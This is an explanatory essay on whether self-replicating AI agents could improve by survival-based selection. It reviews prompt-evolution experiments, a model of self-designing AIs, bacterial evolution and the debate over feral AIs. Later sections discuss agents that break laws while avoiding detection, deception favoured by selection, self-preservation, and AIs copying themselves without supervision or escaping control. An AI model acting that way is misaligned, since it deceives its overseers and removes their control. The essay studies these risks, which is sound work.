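In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them the payment rules or whether their answers were right.

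The twenty founding prompts were rewritten versions of a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions. When an agent went bankrupt, the software chose a parent and had the same model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The model had no information about what the market rewarded, so it could not tailor its changes to increase profits.

Each submitted answer earned 100 units, whether right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a 500-unit fine for each error, and in the other they paid 1 unit per output token. In a neutral control without payments, the software removed two random agents per round and replaced each with a rewritten copy of a randomly chosen agent. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

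| Average over ten runs | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Random replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Output tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest founder's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

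After correction for multiple tests, final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control (p = 0.041 where errors brought fines and p = 0.005 where tokens cost money). Token use rose where errors brought fines, but not significantly more than in the control. The family trees are further evidence of selection. The token market replaced almost exactly as many agents as the control did, but in eight of its ten runs the whole final population descended from one founder, which did not happen in any control run.

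Accuracy fell in the token market even though wrong answers carried no extra penalty, because agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Prompts in that market came to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the control, so it came from how the model solves arithmetic rather than from the market. The same effect occurs in animal breeding, where selecting for one trait also changes others that share a cause with it.

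Where errors brought fines, the improvement took only 18 or 19 replacements per run, less than one full turnover of the population. This suggests that the founding prompts already differed a great deal, and that selection mostly removed the bad ones and spread versions of the good ones. An instruction to work step by step can turn mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, a far larger effect than the improvement from 10% to 12% survival in the worked example. The market also had no outages or other accidents that could bankrupt a good agent, although a streak of wrong answers could.

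### How much the rewriting itself may have contributed

The 29-point rise in the control had a p-value of 0.039 before correction for multiple tests and 0.117 after. If the rise was not due to chance, the rewriting model probably caused it by tending to make prompts more elaborate. Pilgrim and colleagues note that answers in the control became longer as well as more accurate.

Rewriting could account for roughly 11 of the 57 points gained in the market that fined errors, assuming that the rise in the control was real and each rewrite contributed equally. The control replaced a tenth of its agents per round, so by the last round an average prompt had been rewritten about 2.4 times since the founders. The market replaced agents more slowly, and its average was about 0.9 rewrites if the parents were typical. The true share could be larger, since successful parents may have had more rewrites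 behind them than average.

In the token market, any such tendency would have worked against selection, because prompts in the control led to longer answers over time and agents in the market needed shorter ones.

Other experiments confirm that repeated rewriting can push texts in a consistent direction even without selection. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 rewrites without selecting among them, and tested whether texts that started out different became more alike. They define the strength of this attraction as 1 − s, where s is the slope of a property's final value against its initial value, for a property such as length. (This s is unrelated to the selection coefficient.) At a strength of 1, the initial value no longer affects the final one.

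Attraction was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and the instruction in the market was quite open, allowing the model to add or remove constraints and change the framing. The direction also depended on the model, with texts becoming shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. These were older models, and Perez and colleagues measured properties of the text, not how well an agent performs with it. Still, a different rewriting model in the market might have produced a smaller rise in the control, or a fall.

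Without a neutral control, researchers can easily mistake this effect for selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point to an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a game of giving, and the better-performing half survived each generation. Cooperation increased with one model and decreased with another. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a bias in how the models rewrote their strategies might have caused the changes.

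### What the balances added to bankruptcy

Balances partly determined which agents reproduced, since parents came from the five survivors with the highest average profit per round, but they were a noisy guide. A newcomer that answered its only question correctly had an average profit of 100, the highest possible, while an agent that had answered 19 of 20 correctly averaged 75. A lucky newcomer could displace a well-tested agent from the top five. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes the same problem in an evolutionary search for ways to combine small code-writing models. When the search tested each candidate only once, it tended to keep lucky candidates instead of good ones. Averaging five runs lowered the scores by 5–7%, and the paper proposes averaging three to five runs per candidate.

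The balances also could not reliably separate good agents that differed only slightly in accuracy. Agents with 90% and 94% accuracy would earn 50 and 70 units per round on average. If their errors are independent, it would take about 370 rounds for the difference to reach two standard errors, but a run had only 25. Giving every agent the same question reduces the noise somewhat, because a hard question then counts against all of them.

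Bankruptcy was more informative in the token market than in the other one. Charges built up steadily, so an agent's lifespan depended closely on how much it wrote. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer would go bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that used 200 would last until its eleventh. Selection on bankruptcy alone might well have shortened answers in this market, just as selection on lifespan produced networks that could balance a pole.

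At the end of the token runs, the average agent used 160 tokens to earn 100 units, a loss of 60 units per round. The population continued because the software gave every newcomer 1,000 units and kept all twenty places filled. Outside the market, where agents would have to fund their own copies, the population would have run out of money at that rate. In the other market, agents broke even at 80% accuracy and made an average profit of 70 units per round at their final accuracy of 94%.

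Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market that carries still more information. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward the task provides, so money from a final success can reach the agents that made earlier steps possible. Rich agents become parents. Agents with negative wealth leave the market, and a language model writes amended prompts for their replacements based on what went wrong.

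On questions about company finances, this system averaged 52.5% correct, compared with 33.5% without copies of rich agents and 26% without the amended replacements. Learning from failures was thus at least as important as copying successes. But these tests remove entire sources of new agents, so they do not show whether choosing parents by wealth works better than choosing them at random. The rewards also depended on a check of the results, so money served as an evaluator's score in this search.

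### The case that remains untested

Neither Hintze nor Pilgrim and colleagues tested capable agents in an open environment with survival as the only signal. Hintze's organisms reproduced themselves, but the ones that evolved were tiny models with nothing to do except copy or play a simple game. Pilgrim and colleagues used a capable model, but their software made the copies, paid for them and picked the parents. Their agents also faced only one kind of problem under fixed rules, with no outside competitors and no one trying to stop them.

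*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated landscape where they collected energy and could spend it on reproduction. They were not instructed to survive. Where resources were abundant, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. This shows that the agents could sustain themselves there, but a population can grow without its members improving. Measuring improvement would require comparing later generations with earlier ones under the same conditions and establishing that any difference was inherited.

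### A comparison that would isolate signal density

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of how much feedback a search needs. A scaffold is the program that coordinates an agent's model calls and tools, and is part of the harness. A language model proposed 80 scaffolds per run, and the researchers compared searches that tested every scaffold on all 300 tasks, on a random selection of tasks, or not at all.

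Without feedback, the scaffolds stayed relatively poor and improved little. Partial testing produced scaffolds almost as good as full testing did, even though partial scores are unreliable for ranking similar scaffolds. When Luo and colleagues compared pairs whose true scores differed by at most 3 points, scores from 60 randomly chosen tasks put the better one first only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Testing every scaffold on the same 60 tasks, chosen to be the most informative, raised this to 73%. A search can apparently work despite many wrong choices between similar scaffolds, as long as the scores reveal large differences.

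The search without feedback still produced some strong scaffolds, which careful testing at the end could identify. But all the feedback in this study came from test scores, and sixty test results per candidate provide much more information than one death. The experiment still needs to be run with survival as the only feedback.

The market of Pilgrim and colleagues would be a good starting point. Every version would use the same model, founding prompts, questions and rewriting instruction. Only the information behind each removal and each choice of parent would differ:

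| Version | Agents that leave | Parent of the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any agent, by chance | Any remaining agent, by chance |
| Bankruptcy only | Agents with a negative balance | Any solvent agent, by chance |
| Balance | Agents with the lowest balances | One of the five most profitable agents |
| Dense score | Agents with the lowest scores on 100 test questions | One of the five highest-scoring agents |

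The number of replacements must also match across versions, since each one gives the rewriting model another chance to change a prompt. The researchers could run the bankruptcy version first, then make the same number of replacements in each round of the other versions. They would measure progress with a separate test that did not affect selection. A second test on unrelated tasks would show whether the agents had become more capable in general or only better at this market.

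Ten runs per version would probably be too few. If final accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a difference of 20 points between two versions with 80% probability would take about 35 runs of each. Those runs would require 70,000 answers in the four markets, compared with 15,000 in the original experiment. Scoring every new prompt on 100 questions would add about 135,000 more answers, all in the dense-score version. The results should give the gain per answer as well as the gain per round, because the version with the best feedback also uses the most computing.

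In the bankruptcy version, the fines would make agents below 80% accuracy lose money on average, so bankruptcies should remove them fairly quickly. Above that level, bankruptcies become rare, and improvement should slow unless the rewriting model keeps improving prompts by itself. The versions with balances and dense scores should be able to keep improving for longer.

Further runs could vary one property of the signal at a time. A larger starting balance would delay bankruptcy but make it depend less on a few unlucky answers. Requiring parents to pay for their offspring would show whether a population can improve without a subsidy. The researchers could also remove a fixed share of agents at random in each round. They could increase that share until the bankruptcy version did no better than the random one, which would show how much bad luck selection by survival can tolerate in a population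 of twenty.

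## Whether an agent that reasons about its own changes needs less feedback

Most of the changes tested by natural selection are useless because mutations are random. An agent built on a language model can instead read its own files, work out why something failed and choose what to change next. If most of its choices are good, it needs less selection, and it matters less that survival provides so little information. This is the most serious objection to the slow rates of improvement calculated for survival alone.

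*Personality Self-Replicators* describes two processes that would improve such agents. Each agent looks for ways around the obstacles it meets, and selection favours the agents that spread best. A commenter on the essay concluded that the agents could combine the two through "intelligent self-re-design", and the author agreed. Another commenter pointed out that these agents might foresee a threat and adapt before it had killed any of them, which selection cannot do.

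In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that AI systems could find and incorporate ready-made functions. In Avida, populations evolved the function EQU only when simpler functions also brought rewards. An agent that needed EQU could install a software library containing it. The library's developers have already tested it, so the agent doesn't have to collect that feedback itself.

The essay's author is less sure how far this would go, and writes in reply to a comment that much depends on "how successful the average mutation is relative to the parent".

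### Fewer trials at the same cost per trial

If a share q of proposed changes helps, an agent has to try 1/q changes on average to find a helpful one. Raising q from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 therefore cuts the average number of trials a thousandfold, from 10,000 to 10. AlphaEvolve used about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, although the two systems differed in more than their language models.

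The agents still have to find out which of the ten changes works. Detecting an increase in survival from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 copies of each variant, so comparing ten proposals with their parent takes about 42,000 copies. A population of 1,000 agents that each make ten copies would produce that many in just over four generations, whereas testing 10,000 proposals would take about 3,800 generations. If each generation lasts thirty days, testing the ten proposals would still take about four months.

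A higher q also makes a positive result more trustworthy. The test passes 80% of helpful changes and, by chance, 2.5% of useless ones. If one proposal in ten helps, about 78% of those that pass are improvements, compared with only 0.3% if one in 10,000 helps.

Nobody runs this test in an unattended population, and even a good proposal with a selection coefficient of s = 0.2 would need 69 generations to spread through 1,000 agents.

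However, the population might not have to wait for one change to spread, because many agents could improve independently. Suppose every copy contains one new change, and one change in ten raises fitness by 20% while the other nine do nothing. Copies are then 2% fitter than their parents on average, and average fitness doubles in 35 generations without any selection. But if each of the other nine changes lowers fitness by slightly more than 2%, the average gain is zero. The objection therefore depends on both how many changes succeed and how much harm the failed ones do.

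### How often a model's own changes help

Hu and Tang (2026) measured both quantities in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The models wrote four new versions per round, and the researchers scored each one on 600 questions not used for selection.

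The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. In question classification, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites were improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Somewhat stronger models did little better, though even the largest had only 14 billion parameters. Even the lowest q, 4%, was 400 times 1 in 10,000, but accepting every change would have made the models worse on average.

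They therefore needed selection, but a small test is a poor way to select when most proposals are harmful. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by exactly one standard error of the test, it will still appear to be an improvement about 16% of the time, and the apparent gain in those cases will average about half a standard error. The model then keeps the harmful change and records it as an improvement.

Reusing the same test questions adds to the error. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang ran loops that kept any rewrite with a better score. When the loops used the same 16 questions throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Larger tests led to larger true gains in question classification but not in school mathematics, so more precise feedback does not always seem to help, perhaps because there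 are sometimes too few good rewrites to find.

### Learning from written accounts of failure

The transcript of a failed attempt can show why it failed, while a score shows only that it did. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information to improve the prompts of AI systems. It runs a system on a few tasks and collects the system's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the evaluator, such as error messages. A language model reads this record and rewrites one prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool of possible parents for later versions.

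One of the systems answered questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt for the second search told it only to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The evolved prompt told it to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the system should search for the region. A score alone could have led to the same instruction only after many more guesses.

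Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights using numerical rewards. They ran both methods on Qwen3 8B and counted rollouts, or scored attempts at a task. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and raised the average score on six benchmarks by 3.7 points. GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark and raised the average by 9.6 points. GRPO did better on one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

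The comparison does not isolate the effect of written feedback, because one method changed prompts and the other changed weights. GEPA found its best prompts using only 79 to 737 rollouts that the model learned from. Most of the other rollouts went to validation, which helps GEPA choose among prompts but gives the model no information about how to write them. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that used 20 full validations instead of 30 and led on seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark, so some of this validation is avoidable.

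Selection also accounted for much of the gain. GEPA keeps any prompt that is best on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and draws parents from this varied group. When Agrawal and colleagues always chose the prompt with the highest average score as the parent, the average gain on four benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The model had the same written feedback in both cases, but the greedy search kept trying to refine one good prompt and stalled.

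Later results with GEPA vary widely:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), with a DeepSeek model on 250 mathematics problems | From 85.2% to 90.8% correct in a single optimization run |
| *Reinforced Agent* (2026), starting from hand-written prompts for checking another agent's tool calls | Gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures |
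| *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), matching human judgments of people's actions | No better prompt in about 8,000 scored responses |

In the last case, each response scored 1 if it matched the human response in endorsing or rejecting an action, and 0 otherwise. A transcript may help little there, since a mismatch does not show what the instruction should have been.

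### Faster signals that selection can shape

Animals evolved the ability to learn from pain, hunger and success, which gives faster feedback than survival alone. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms with 20 genes, where only one combination of gene settings was useful. If every gene is fixed at random, about one organism in a million has that combination.

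They left about half of the genes undecided at the start and let each organism try up to 1,000 random settings of those genes during its life. Under these conditions, about one organism in 1,800 finds the combination. Organisms that found it sooner had more offspring, which favoured those born with more of the right settings. Learning thus gave partial solutions a reproductive advantage, much as the rewards for simpler functions did in Avida.

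The organisms in this model could recognise the right combination as soon as they found it. An agent whose only feedback is survival has no such signal, so selection would have to produce one.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed how comparing whole lifetimes can produce a signal that agents can use at every step. They gave simulated agents an internal reward to learn from, and compared many possible reward functions by how much food the agents ate over a lifetime. In one experiment, boxes contained no food during the first half of an agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes, so the agents already knew how to do it when food appeared.

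Self-replicating agents could inherit something similar, such as a test in their files for checking proposed changes. Even a mediocre test could help, because selecting on a precise score that is only weakly correlated with fitness can at first improve fitness faster than selecting on survival. The argument for reasoning agents is strongest here, because they might write a useful test immediately instead of waiting for one to evolve.

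### What survivors cannot see

To write its own tests, an agent needs some information about what kills agents, but the agents that die may leave no record. GEPA learns from complete transcripts of failures, but a parent whose copy stops responding may detect only that it stopped, not whether the cause was a bad instruction, an unpaid bill or an outage.

Survivors can easily credit the wrong cause. If the line that raises survival from 10% to 12% saves some copies and harms none, five out of six survivors that carry it would have survived without it. An agent that credited the line for its survival would usually be wrong, even though the line does help. It could give an equally convincing explanation for a line that does nothing.

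If a host warns an agent about an unpaid bill, the agent can learn from that one message what is wrong and how it might fix it, while one copy's survival or death gives almost no information about whether a line helps. Reasoning should therefore speed up improvement most against threats that agents can observe and understand while still running. It helps less against small risks or risks with hidden causes, for which agents still need to observe many outcomes.

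A test can also measure the wrong thing from the start. In the simulated market that charged for every token, an agent might reasonably have tested its changes on arithmetic problems. But accuracy and token use rose together, so changes that did well on the test would have bankrupted it sooner. Better reasoning does not remove this risk, because an agent that is good at proposing changes can pursue a harmful target just as effectively. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found an instruction that was padded with irrelevant facts and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

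A test can stop predicting survival when conditions change. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used the optimizer GEPA to improve an agent on a set of difficult command-line tasks, then added new tasks. The agent's pass rate on the first set rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the enlarged set, the optimized agent passed 54.5% of the tasks, and the original agent passed 56.8%. After a second round of optimization on all the tasks, the optimized agent passed 72.7%.

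The drop below the unchanged agent's score is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. The percentages fit 12 tasks at first and 22 later, each attempted twice, so the difference may be a single attempt. Wang and colleagues also work for a company whose own method came first in the comparison. The prompt is better evidence, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons about individual tasks.

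Agents in an open environment would have to notice when their test stopped predicting survival. If high scorers once survived at a rate of 12% and low scorers at 10%, but both now survive at the same rate, detecting the change reliably takes about 3,800 copies in each group. The test gives faster feedback between these checks, but each check has to wait to see which copies survive.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

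*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models how selection acts when programs design their own descendants. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that people decide to give its descendants.

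Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, and every successor is worse than the last, there is no better program for selection to favour. Harris shows that long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a program's line of descent multiplies each generation. For example, if a program doubles its numbers in the first generation but its descendants halve in number every generation after that, it has 0.004 descendants for each original copy after ten generations. A program whose line grows by 10% per generation has 2.6. Selection eventually favours lines that keep designing good successors, even if other programs do better at first.

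Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has its parent's fitness and produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each success while other descendants try new designs. They also take over in the end, much as exact copiers in Hintze's populations displaced those that still mutated. Hintze's populations stopped improving long before they reached a good solution, but Harris's proof assumes unlimited time for the search.

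The proof follows expected numbers of descendants, so accidents and drift play no part, and a slightly better line wins however long that takes. It therefore does not establish how fast improvement would be. The programs also cannot change how they design successors in response to what happens to other programs, the ability the objection relies on. The model supports only the conclusion that the ability to design successors does not guarantee improvement unless something preserves the good designs.

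Higher fitness does not necessarily mean greater usefulness. Harris shows that if human evaluators reward both capability and successful deception, and the two add to fitness independently, selection under the same conditions maximises both.

### Separating selection, planning and newer models

Harris also derives a form of the Price equation, which separates two ways that average fitness can change in one generation:

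change in average fitness = (variance in fitness ÷ average fitness) + average change from parent to copy

The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of the changes, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves. Random mutation usually makes the second term negative, while good planning makes it positive.

In the worked example, selection raised average survival from 11% to 11.09% in one generation, a relative gain of about 0.8%. If the agents' redesigns made copies 0.8% fitter than their parents on average, planning would contribute as much as selection, while redesigns that made copies 0.8% less fit would cancel the gain from selection. When selection is this weak, even slightly good or bad judgment about changes can determine whether the population improves.

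The neutral control in the simulated market was meant to measure the average effect of rewriting alone, so it kept the rewriting and removed selection. Accuracy in the control rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Hu and Tang found a negative average effect in a different task with much smaller models. For capable agents in an open environment, the average effect could be positive or negative, and it could change as the easy improvements run out.

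A newer language model from a developer can also raise performance, even if the inherited files stay the same. Agrawal and colleagues happened to test such a switch by taking prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B and running them on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average scores on the six benchmarks were:

| | Original prompts | Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 62.0 |

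Changing both the model and the prompts raised the score by 16.8 points, of which the model switch accounts for 7 to 8 and the evolved prompts for 9 to 10. Almost half the gain came from a model that the search had not improved, so someone who measured only the total might mistakenly credit the whole gain to evolution.

The evolved prompts kept most of their value on the new model, so a model upgrade does not necessarily erase a lineage's gains. In a population that rents its models, every agent can receive the upgrade at the same time, which raises performance without favouring any inherited file, unless some files work better with the new model. To measure how fast such a population improves by its own efforts, researchers would have to run its earlier and later files on the same model.

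## Evidence from biology: pathogens, breeding and feral animals

Bacteria adapt by survival and copying alone, sometimes within days. Experiments show which conditions allow such rapid change, and we can then ask whether a population of AI agents would meet them.

### Drug resistance on a large plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, let *E. coli* spread across a 120 by 60 centimetre plate. The plate had zones with increasing concentrations of an antibiotic, covered by a layer of soft gel in which bacteria could swim. As *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* explains, the bacteria first used up the nutrients in the drug-free zone. Resistant mutants could then move into the next zone and feed there.

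In one run with the antibiotic trimethoprim, bacteria took 44 hours to enter the first drug zone, which contained three times the concentration that normally inhibits growth, according to The Evolution and Medicine Review. Within 11 days, *E. coli* had evolved resistance to about 1,000 times the normal inhibitory concentration, according to Doncaster's *Antibiotic resistance*. A later study, *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, used the same method with ampicillin. The bacteria reached the strongest zone within nine days, and their resistance rose more than 400-fold.

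*E. coli* divides every 20 to 30 minutes in good conditions, so 11 days allow at most about 800 generations. The real number was probably much lower, because the drug slows growth and the bacteria need time to swim between zones. The plate would hold a population of 72 billion at ten million cells per square centimetre, which is a modest density for bacteria.

Survival was also far more informative on the plate than in the worked example, where a helpful line raised an agent's survival from 10% to 12%. A cell without a suitable mutation could not grow in the next zone, so almost every cell that started a colony there had a helpful mutation.

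The mutant did not have to displace its rivals either. Baym points out in Science News Explores' *Scientists watch germs evolve into superbugs* that a bacterium on a flat surface only has to survive in the space next to it, not be the best in the whole community. If it divides every half hour in an empty zone, it can have a billion descendants in 15 hours.

The size of the steps mattered too. In a separate test, bacteria could not go directly from no drug to 3,000 times the inhibitory concentration, but they could get there through a middle zone of suitable strength. The simpler functions in Avida had a similar effect. For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be a series of unused sources of income, each slightly harder to earn from than the last.

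### Fifteen years to use citrate

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in separate flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where about 5 million cells grow to about 500 million. This takes between six and seven generations, and Nature Documentaries' *Bacteria Evolution on a MEGA Petri Plate* (2016) reported a total of more than 65,000 generations.

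Each transfer discards 99% of the cells at random, so whether any one cell survives is mostly luck. But with 5 million survivors, chance shifts the share of a common variant by only about 0.02 percentage points per transfer, compared with 1.6 points per generation in the population of 1,000 agents. Selection in the flasks could therefore act on very small advantages, and all twelve populations evolved to grow faster on glucose. Much of that gain came in the first few thousand generations.

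The flasks also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that cells in one population evolved the ability to do this after 15 years, or more than 30,000 generations. After 30 years and about 65 trillion new cells across the twelve flasks, no other population had evolved it.

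Many biologists explain the delay by historical contingency, meaning that the decisive mutation helped only cells that already had certain other mutations. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) questions how much the experiment shows about contingency. In earlier work with van Hofwegen, Minnich and Hovde grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, and cells that could use it appeared after as few as 12 generations. Those cultures spent long periods barely growing, so the number of generations understates the time involved. Still, the ability appeared much sooner when the cells had little else to live on.

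*E. coli* already had a gene for taking up citrate, but it was normally active only without oxygen. So even in Lenski's flasks, the ability to take up citrate with oxygen present evolved from an existing gene.

A population of 1,000 agents, each making ten copies per generation, would test far fewer variants than one flask did:

| Population | Copies made in 15 years | Time for 30,000 generations |
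| --- | --- | --- |
| One of Lenski's flasks | 2.7 trillion | 13 years |
| 1,000 agents with one-day generations | 55 million | 82 years |
| 1,000 agents with thirty-day generations | 1.8 million | 2,500 years |

To find a useful change as quickly as the rare one appeared in the flask, agents with one-day generations would need such a change to be about 50,000 times as likely per copy. With thirty-day generations, it would have to be about 1.5 million times as likely. Agents that choose their changes might achieve that for some problems, but a useful change would still need time to spread.

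### What breeders gain by measuring a trait

Animal breeders work with small populations and long generations, but they can change a trait quickly because they measure it in each animal and choose the parents. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes for tameness, starting with about 130 animals. His team tested how each young fox reacted to people and let only the tamest breed. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the experiment, reported that 18% of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth.

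The foxes came from fur farms, so people had probably been selecting them for life in captivity long before Belyaev began. Still, the fox experiment used only about 45,000 animals in 40 years, while one of Lenski's flasks produces ten thousand times as many cells in a day.

Survival alone would have selected for tameness only if tame foxes had lived longer or left more young. Belyaev's team could select for tameness whether or not it helped the foxes survive, and an accident could not make a fox seem tamer than it was. For the same reasons, the breeder's equation predicts a large response to selection when the trait is measured accurately.

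A breeder measures only the chosen trait. Charles Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, that people can select only on "external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. An AI developer likewise improves whatever the benchmark measures and may miss a weakness that would matter in an open environment.

### The dispute over who controls reproduction

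Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries will select AIs for selfish traits. By "selfish" he means that an AI spreads its own information at the expense of others, with or without intending to. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and will generally do better, so its design is more likely to spread.

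Hendrycks does not find it useful to distinguish natural from artificial selection here. Developers choose which AIs to build, but competition often forces them to choose whatever keeps them in business.

Boudry and Friederich reply that who does the selecting matters a great deal. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, they argue, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for being lethal. But competition can also favour safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer.

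The philosophers agree with Hendrycks about one case, feral AIs. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources, selection could produce the dangerous traits he describes.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that this kind of ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They also doubt that breeding would keep AIs under control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect human control over reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control.

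In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example is weak because skill at chess does not help a program copy itself, while skill at writing and running software could.

Boudry and the three researchers also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He quotes their view that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", but compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Both descriptions may fit, because users who pick a model they like are breeding it, but they don't control a copy that starts further copies without anyone's approval.

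Boudry shortened his essay into a commentary for the journal *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). It says the three researchers' assessment of how close we are to dangerous evolution is "overstated". In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection when harm could be serious or irreversible. They concede that the self-copying seen so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

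Their reply also argues that people will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to detect. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing the failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but notes that animal breeders also selected on outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. He objects to the precautionary principle because it neglects the benefits people lose when they reject a technology. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how urgent the danger is than about that policy.

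Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They want assessors to check what a system passes on, whether it can replicate and produce variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the variants have to resources such as browsers and cloud computing. Some of the proposed limits are simple prohibitions, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment.

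These checks concern whether a system could evolve, not how fast it would improve. But Rana and Singh also ask developers to keep lineage records of the inherited parts. If the records included when each copy was made and how long it lasted, researchers could use them to estimate generation times and selection coefficients.

### What the dispute implies about speed

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than on elapsed time. He argues that several AI generations could pass within minutes, and so millions or billions within a human lifetime.

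Shorter generations speed up selection only if the differences between variants affect survival or copying within a generation. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria compete for glucose every day. Suppose agents copy themselves every minute and fail mainly because they cannot pay a monthly bill. About 43,000 generations would pass between bills, and the bill would not favour one variant over another during that time. Faster copying could still be an advantage, but it would not make agents better at paying.

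Hendrycks also cites Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. This means heritable variation in fitness, so even large differences in the agents' instructions would not speed up adaptation if all the agents survived and copied themselves equally well.

He says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents and that competition will be weak. The calculations for a thousand expensive agents support the claim that adaptation will be slow when survival is the only feedback. They do not refute his main argument, which is about AIs that companies develop, because companies can test their products before releasing them.

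Boudry writes in one essay that a desire for self-preservation would have to be programmed or evolve over "thousands of generations of blind selection", and in the other he mentions millions of rounds. He does not derive either figure. With one-day generations, 5,000 generations would take 14 years, and a million would take more than 2,700. His figures are for the desire for self-preservation, so they don't show how long agents would need to become better at particular tasks or at paying for their computing.

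According to the HUN-REN Centre, Luc Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". He and his co-authors point out that AIs could inherit what earlier ones learned during their lives. In their reply to Boudry, however, the three researchers write that any speculation about the timescale calls for "restrained confidence". They give no number of generations or rate.

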